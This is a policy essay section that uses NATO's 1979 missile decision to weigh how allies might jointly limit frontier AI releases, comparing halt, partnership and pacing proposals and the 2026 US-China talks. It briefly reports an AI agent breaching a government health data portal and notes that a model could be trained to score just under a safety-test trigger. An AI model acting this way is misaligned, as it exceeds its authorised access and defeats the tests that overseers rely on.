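Under NATO's 1979 decision, the United States supplied the missiles, and the allies that agreed to host them bore most of the political burden. Under a shared limit on AI deployment, the United States would give up the most, because it currently has the leading developers. Its companies would have to postpone releases, and its government would risk losing part of its lead over China. Most allies have no frontier developers and would lose only early access to some new models.

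The inequality from the first section shows how the allies could still agree. A state joins if p·L + V + R ≥ C, where L is the harm the limit would prevent and C is what the state gives up by holding back. Suppose the leading state thinks the danger is small and two allies think it is large.

| State | p·L | R | C | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 10 | 2 | 30 | −18 |
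| Ally A | 30 | 0 | 5 | +25 |
| Ally B | 30 | 0 | 5 | +25 |

The leading state refuses if it is offered nothing. But the allies have a joint surplus of 50, so agreement is possible if they can transfer something worth 18 to the leading state. If they split the transfer equally, each gives up 9 and keeps 16. Either ally could provide the whole 18 and still be better off by 7, so each has a reason to wait for the other to do it.

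The leading state also has to believe the offer. If it sees only an even chance that the allies will keep their word, it values a promise of 36 at 18. If it puts the chance below 0.36, even a promise of all 50 is too little.

Part of C depends on what a rival does. Suppose 20 of the 30 is the damage the leading state expects if it holds back and a rival catches up. If the rival accepted the same limit, and the leading state could verify this, C would fall to 10. The leading state would then join without payment, because p·L and R already total 12.

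President Trump's public statements fit the numbers for the leading state fairly well. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and estimated that it led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These statements suggest that p·L is low but not zero, and that C is high.

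### What allies could offer

American AI developers depend heavily on other countries, as Belfield (2024) shows in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. American companies design the most advanced chips and run the data centres that use them, but the supply chain between those two stages goes mainly through ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and companies in South Korea and Japan. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity for data centres, and Britain and Canada have skilled AI researchers.

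Most of this already reaches American companies, however, so a promise by Taiwan's government to let TSMC keep selling chips would add nothing to V. A threat to stop the sales would raise R, the harm the United States suffers by refusing, but it would also hurt TSMC.

Belfield considers a more ambitious threat, in which the allies build frontier AI together and withhold their resources from a purely American project. He thinks this threat might give them some leverage, but doubts they could carry it out, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. Washington can also restrict chips itself. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to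 stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres, but it also makes companies in those countries depend on American permission.

Allies would do better to offer something new. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could tighten their controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. This would help protect the American lead during a pause and so lower C. European governments could offer sites and electricity to developers that respect the limit. The EU could also exempt models that pass joint safety tests from a separate European review.

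Faster European approval would benefit the companies directly, whereas a payment to the US Treasury would do little for a developer that has to postpone a product. Similarly, a grant to the Turkish treasury did little for the deputies who voted in 2003. Joint testing could also appeal to Washington, as it may have when Britain got early access to American models in October.

All these promises are harder to believe because the United States would lose sales and time immediately, while a new power supply or a change in European rules could take years. The allies could deliver the benefits in instalments and renew the limit on the same dates, so that neither side would have to trust the other for longer than one period.

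### Less time and uneven trust

Governments could agree on a limit more easily if they had plenty of time to negotiate. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI makes allied decisions harder by leaving less time for them. If a system detects a rival's mobile missile launchers leaving their garrison, leaders have to respond before the launchers disperse. One government may manage that, but several governments with different interests may still be negotiating after the launchers have dispersed.

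Allies also trust AI to different degrees. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of respondents in Japan trusted AI, compared with 17 percent in South Korea, 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. Officials often cannot ask a system to explain its conclusion, so one government may act on a warning that another dismisses. Adversaries can make these disagreements worse. During a crisis, a fake video of an American president questioning the alliance could revive allies' fear of abandonment, and they would lose time checking whether it was real.

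Lin-Greenberg's case rests mostly on alliance theory and examples, and the survey gives little evidence of how officials would treat a particular system. But the argument about time has a good precedent. Before 1978, NATO analysts thought the Warsaw Pact needed 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave allied leaders about a week to decide what to do. As Soviet forces improved, the analysts cut their estimates to 14 days for the preparation and four days for the decision. NATO responded by letting senior commanders order some defensive measures without political approval. It also improved its communications and held more exercises.

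Lin-Greenberg recommends a similar delegation of authority for military AI, although he warns that junior commanders may use force in ways their governments did not want. Delegation is less dangerous for model releases, because wrongly stopping a release causes a delay, while wrongly firing a missile can start a war. The delay can still harm those who need the model to defend their networks.

### A possible procedure

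NATO took 26 months to get from its first formal work on new missiles in October 1977 to its decision in December 1979. Frontier models arrive much faster. Anthropic disclosed a model called Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*) and released Mythos 5 nine weeks later. At that pace, a company would release about a dozen leading models during a consultation as long as NATO's. Allies would therefore have to agree on rules before knowing which model the rules would stop.

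A procedure adapted from 1979 could have five parts:

1. A joint technical group, like the High Level Group, assesses what new models can do.
2. A separate group, like the Special Group, prepares for talks with China and other rivals.
3. The members agree on a limit with a stated trigger and a review date.
4. Members that comply get access to the models and the test results.
5. Governments that cannot accept a part of the agreement record a reservation.

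The technical group would handle information that is dangerous to share, such as how to get around a model's safeguards. Lin-Greenberg points out that rivals can target the ally that protects its data worst. The group could therefore start with the few governments that have their own testing institutes and give others temporary seats, as the Nuclear Planning Group did. Lin-Greenberg also suggests secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The institutes could use it to count how many of them had seen the same failure. It would be less useful for persuading a minister that the failure was serious, since the minister would want to know what had happened.

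Private ownership is a bigger problem for the technical group than secrecy. In 1979 the American government owned the missiles and could brief its allies on them freely. A testing institute gets access to a frontier model only if the company submits it, and the American government showed in September that it can ask companies not to submit their models. The United States would have to make submission compulsory, or the companies would have to promise all the members that they will submit their models.

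The group for talks with rivals should be separate so that diplomats do not soften the technical findings to suit a negotiation. The United States would probably negotiate alone, as it did with Moscow, and show the allies its papers beforehand. The group would also have to decide what happens if China refuses any limit. One option is a clause that ends the limit once a rival releases a comparable model. The United States would then give up less by accepting the limit, but the limit might end quickly if Chinese models keep catching up as fast as Kimi K3 seemed to.

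The trigger would need to be more precise than the vague wording NATO has often used to reach agreement, because a company needs to know whether it can release a model next week. Ruud Lubbers gave his Dutch missile decision a number and a date, and the allies could do the same. For example, they might agree to hold back any model that completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in at least 5 of 20 attempts. A developer could train its model to score just below that threshold, so the technical group would need to keep some of its tests secret and revise them at each review.

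Once a model reached the trigger, the release would stop automatically while governments consulted. They would have to settle in advance how the hold ends, because under the consensus rule this determines what a single government can do:

| Rule | What one objecting government can do |
|---|---|
| The hold starts only if all members agree | Prevent it |
| The hold starts automatically and ends only if all members agree | Keep the model off the market indefinitely |
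| The hold starts automatically and ends after 14 days unless all members agree to extend it | End it after 14 days |

Washington would never let one small ally keep an American product off the market indefinitely. It might accept the rule in the last row, because it could always end the hold by objecting to an extension, though objecting in front of its allies would do it some political damage. Two weeks would have been slightly too short for the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted 18 days.

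Allies could easily verify that a company had not released a model to the public, since customers would notice a release. It would be harder for them to tell whether the company was using the model for its own research or had given it to an American intelligence agency. An exemption for government use would make the limit less burdensome for Washington, but allies would have to accept that the United States has a capability they lack.

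This makes shared access more important. The first exemption in June left allies out, so a written right to early access for hospitals and power companies in every complying country would benefit them. But every additional user increases the risk of a leak. Belfield suggests a stronger incentive, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. That would work on most countries but not on the United States, whose companies design the chips and whose government already controls their export.

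Belgium and the Netherlands stayed inside the 1979 decision by recording reservations. The effect of a reservation to an AI limit would depend on which country made it. If Portugal declined to apply the limit, hardly any frontier models would escape it, but if the United States declined, almost all of them would.

### Treaty, partnership or a slower pace

The most demanding current proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Authorities would have to approve and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times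 the upper limit, and training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 20 times as much as the limit, by Belfield's figure. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

The United States and China would run this agreement through an executive council. Scher and colleagues would let other powerful states join later, but prefer to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other countries would get benefits for joining, such as access to AI infrastructure, and might face sanctions for refusing. American allies would have less say than they had in 1979. But unlike an agreement among allies, the plan would include China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and that the political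 will for it does not yet exist.

Belfield himself prefers something closer to an alliance project. The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs, which might require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment by 2030. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, whose partner countries are divided into three tiers that reflect how much each paid and affect how much technology it receives and when it gets its aircraft. He also notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and high costs. Allies would have a vote because the project would need their money and resources. Belfield judges such a partnership safer and more legitimate than private or purely national projects, but less feasible than either.

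A partnership would limit AI deployment only once the remaining frontier projects had joined and the partners could decide together when to release a model.

Leaders of the laboratories have proposed something looser. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. According to VOA, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", though he was less specific about what they should do instead.

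| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | The allies' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, perhaps others later | Join for benefits or face pressure |
| Partnership (Belfield) | Releases, once other projects have joined | The United States, allies and companies | Pay, supply resources and vote |
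| Pacing (Amodei) | The speed of frontier development | Companies first, governments later | A possible role in global cooperation |

The partnership offers allies the most influence, but pacing could start soonest because companies can admit evaluators without waiting for a treaty. Pacing is also the easiest to abandon, since a company that slows down loses customers to competitors that don't. Allies could make it more durable by asking to include their own experts among the evaluators. Those experts could then give the joint technical group information that no government could get from outside the companies.

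### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think that any international limit on AI would harm the United States. They argue that China favours arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies ignore it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet arms control. The INF Treaty only partly supports them, because Moscow did destroy its missiles and the United States accused it of cheating only much later.

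A limit among allies would largely avoid the problem of cheating, since, according to Dodge and Hochberg, courts in allied countries enforce treaties. But it would strengthen their other objection, because only the allies would slow down. A clause that ends the limit when a rival catches up would reduce the risk of falling behind, but the allies might notice too late that China had a comparable model, particularly if China did not release it.

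They also argue that nobody could verify a limit. The same model can help a lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist on the same day, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it. They cite Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. An agreement that shares AI models with those who comply could repeat that mistake.

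Belfield, like Scher and colleagues, replies in effect that inspectors should monitor chips rather than models. Training frontier models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. According to Belfield, many of the steps in making these chips are limited to one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Dodge and Hochberg do not think inspections or ceilings can control computing power. Governments could probably count large groups of chips, but finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Counting would also become less useful if developers learned to build equally capable models with far fewer chips, and Belfield and Scher and colleagues concede that this would weaken their proposals.

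The dispute is partly about whether nuclear weapons are a good model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the comparison, arguing that the dangers are of similar size, that nuclear talks are the best record of hostile powers building verifiable agreements, and that AI researchers already understand the basic ideas. The last reason makes the analogy convenient but no more accurate.

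They also describe where the comparison with nuclear arms control fails. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so it doesn't need visible factories as missiles do. It also changes faster than nuclear weapons, which developed over decades, so a model may be outdated before negotiators finish. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

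The analogy is therefore more useful for understanding how allies negotiate than how they inspect. Bonn's demand for a second host country had nothing to do with physics, and a government asked to restrain its companies may make similar demands. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for binding limits on military AI. They point instead to confidence-building measures, through which governments show one another what they are doing without promising to stop.

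### The US-China dialogue and the White House accord

The talks between Washington and Beijing are so far closer to confidence-building than to a limit. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

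Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

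Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not take "major military actions" on its own (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this, so Washington and Beijing could later disagree about whether it was a promise, as Seoul and Beijing did over the "three noes". Mint reported that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations, but in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He may accept rules that each country makes for itself, but those would not be enough for a shared limit.

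The published terms give allies no part in the dialogue, and there is no sign of a body like the Special Consultative Group, where allies discussed the American position in the 1980s. Allies have a direct interest in the incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says Australia reported that an OpenAI agent, a program that acts on its own, had breached a government health data portal. As designed, the channel would let Washington warn Beijing about such an agent without telling Canberra. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. If the United States adopts such rules, it could send the same reports to its allies with little extra effort.

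China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI and calls its AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A central UN role would give American allies a seat alongside every other state, but Washington would very likely refuse it.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the companies and the US government. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did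 not sign.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

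None of these deadlines requires a company to hold back a model, and no allied government signed the accord or is known to have attended the meeting. The auditors could still gather evidence from inside the companies, which a joint technical group would need most, but Washington and the companies would have to agree to share it. EU leaders plan to discuss AI on 5 February, five days after the standards are due, and could ask to see them.
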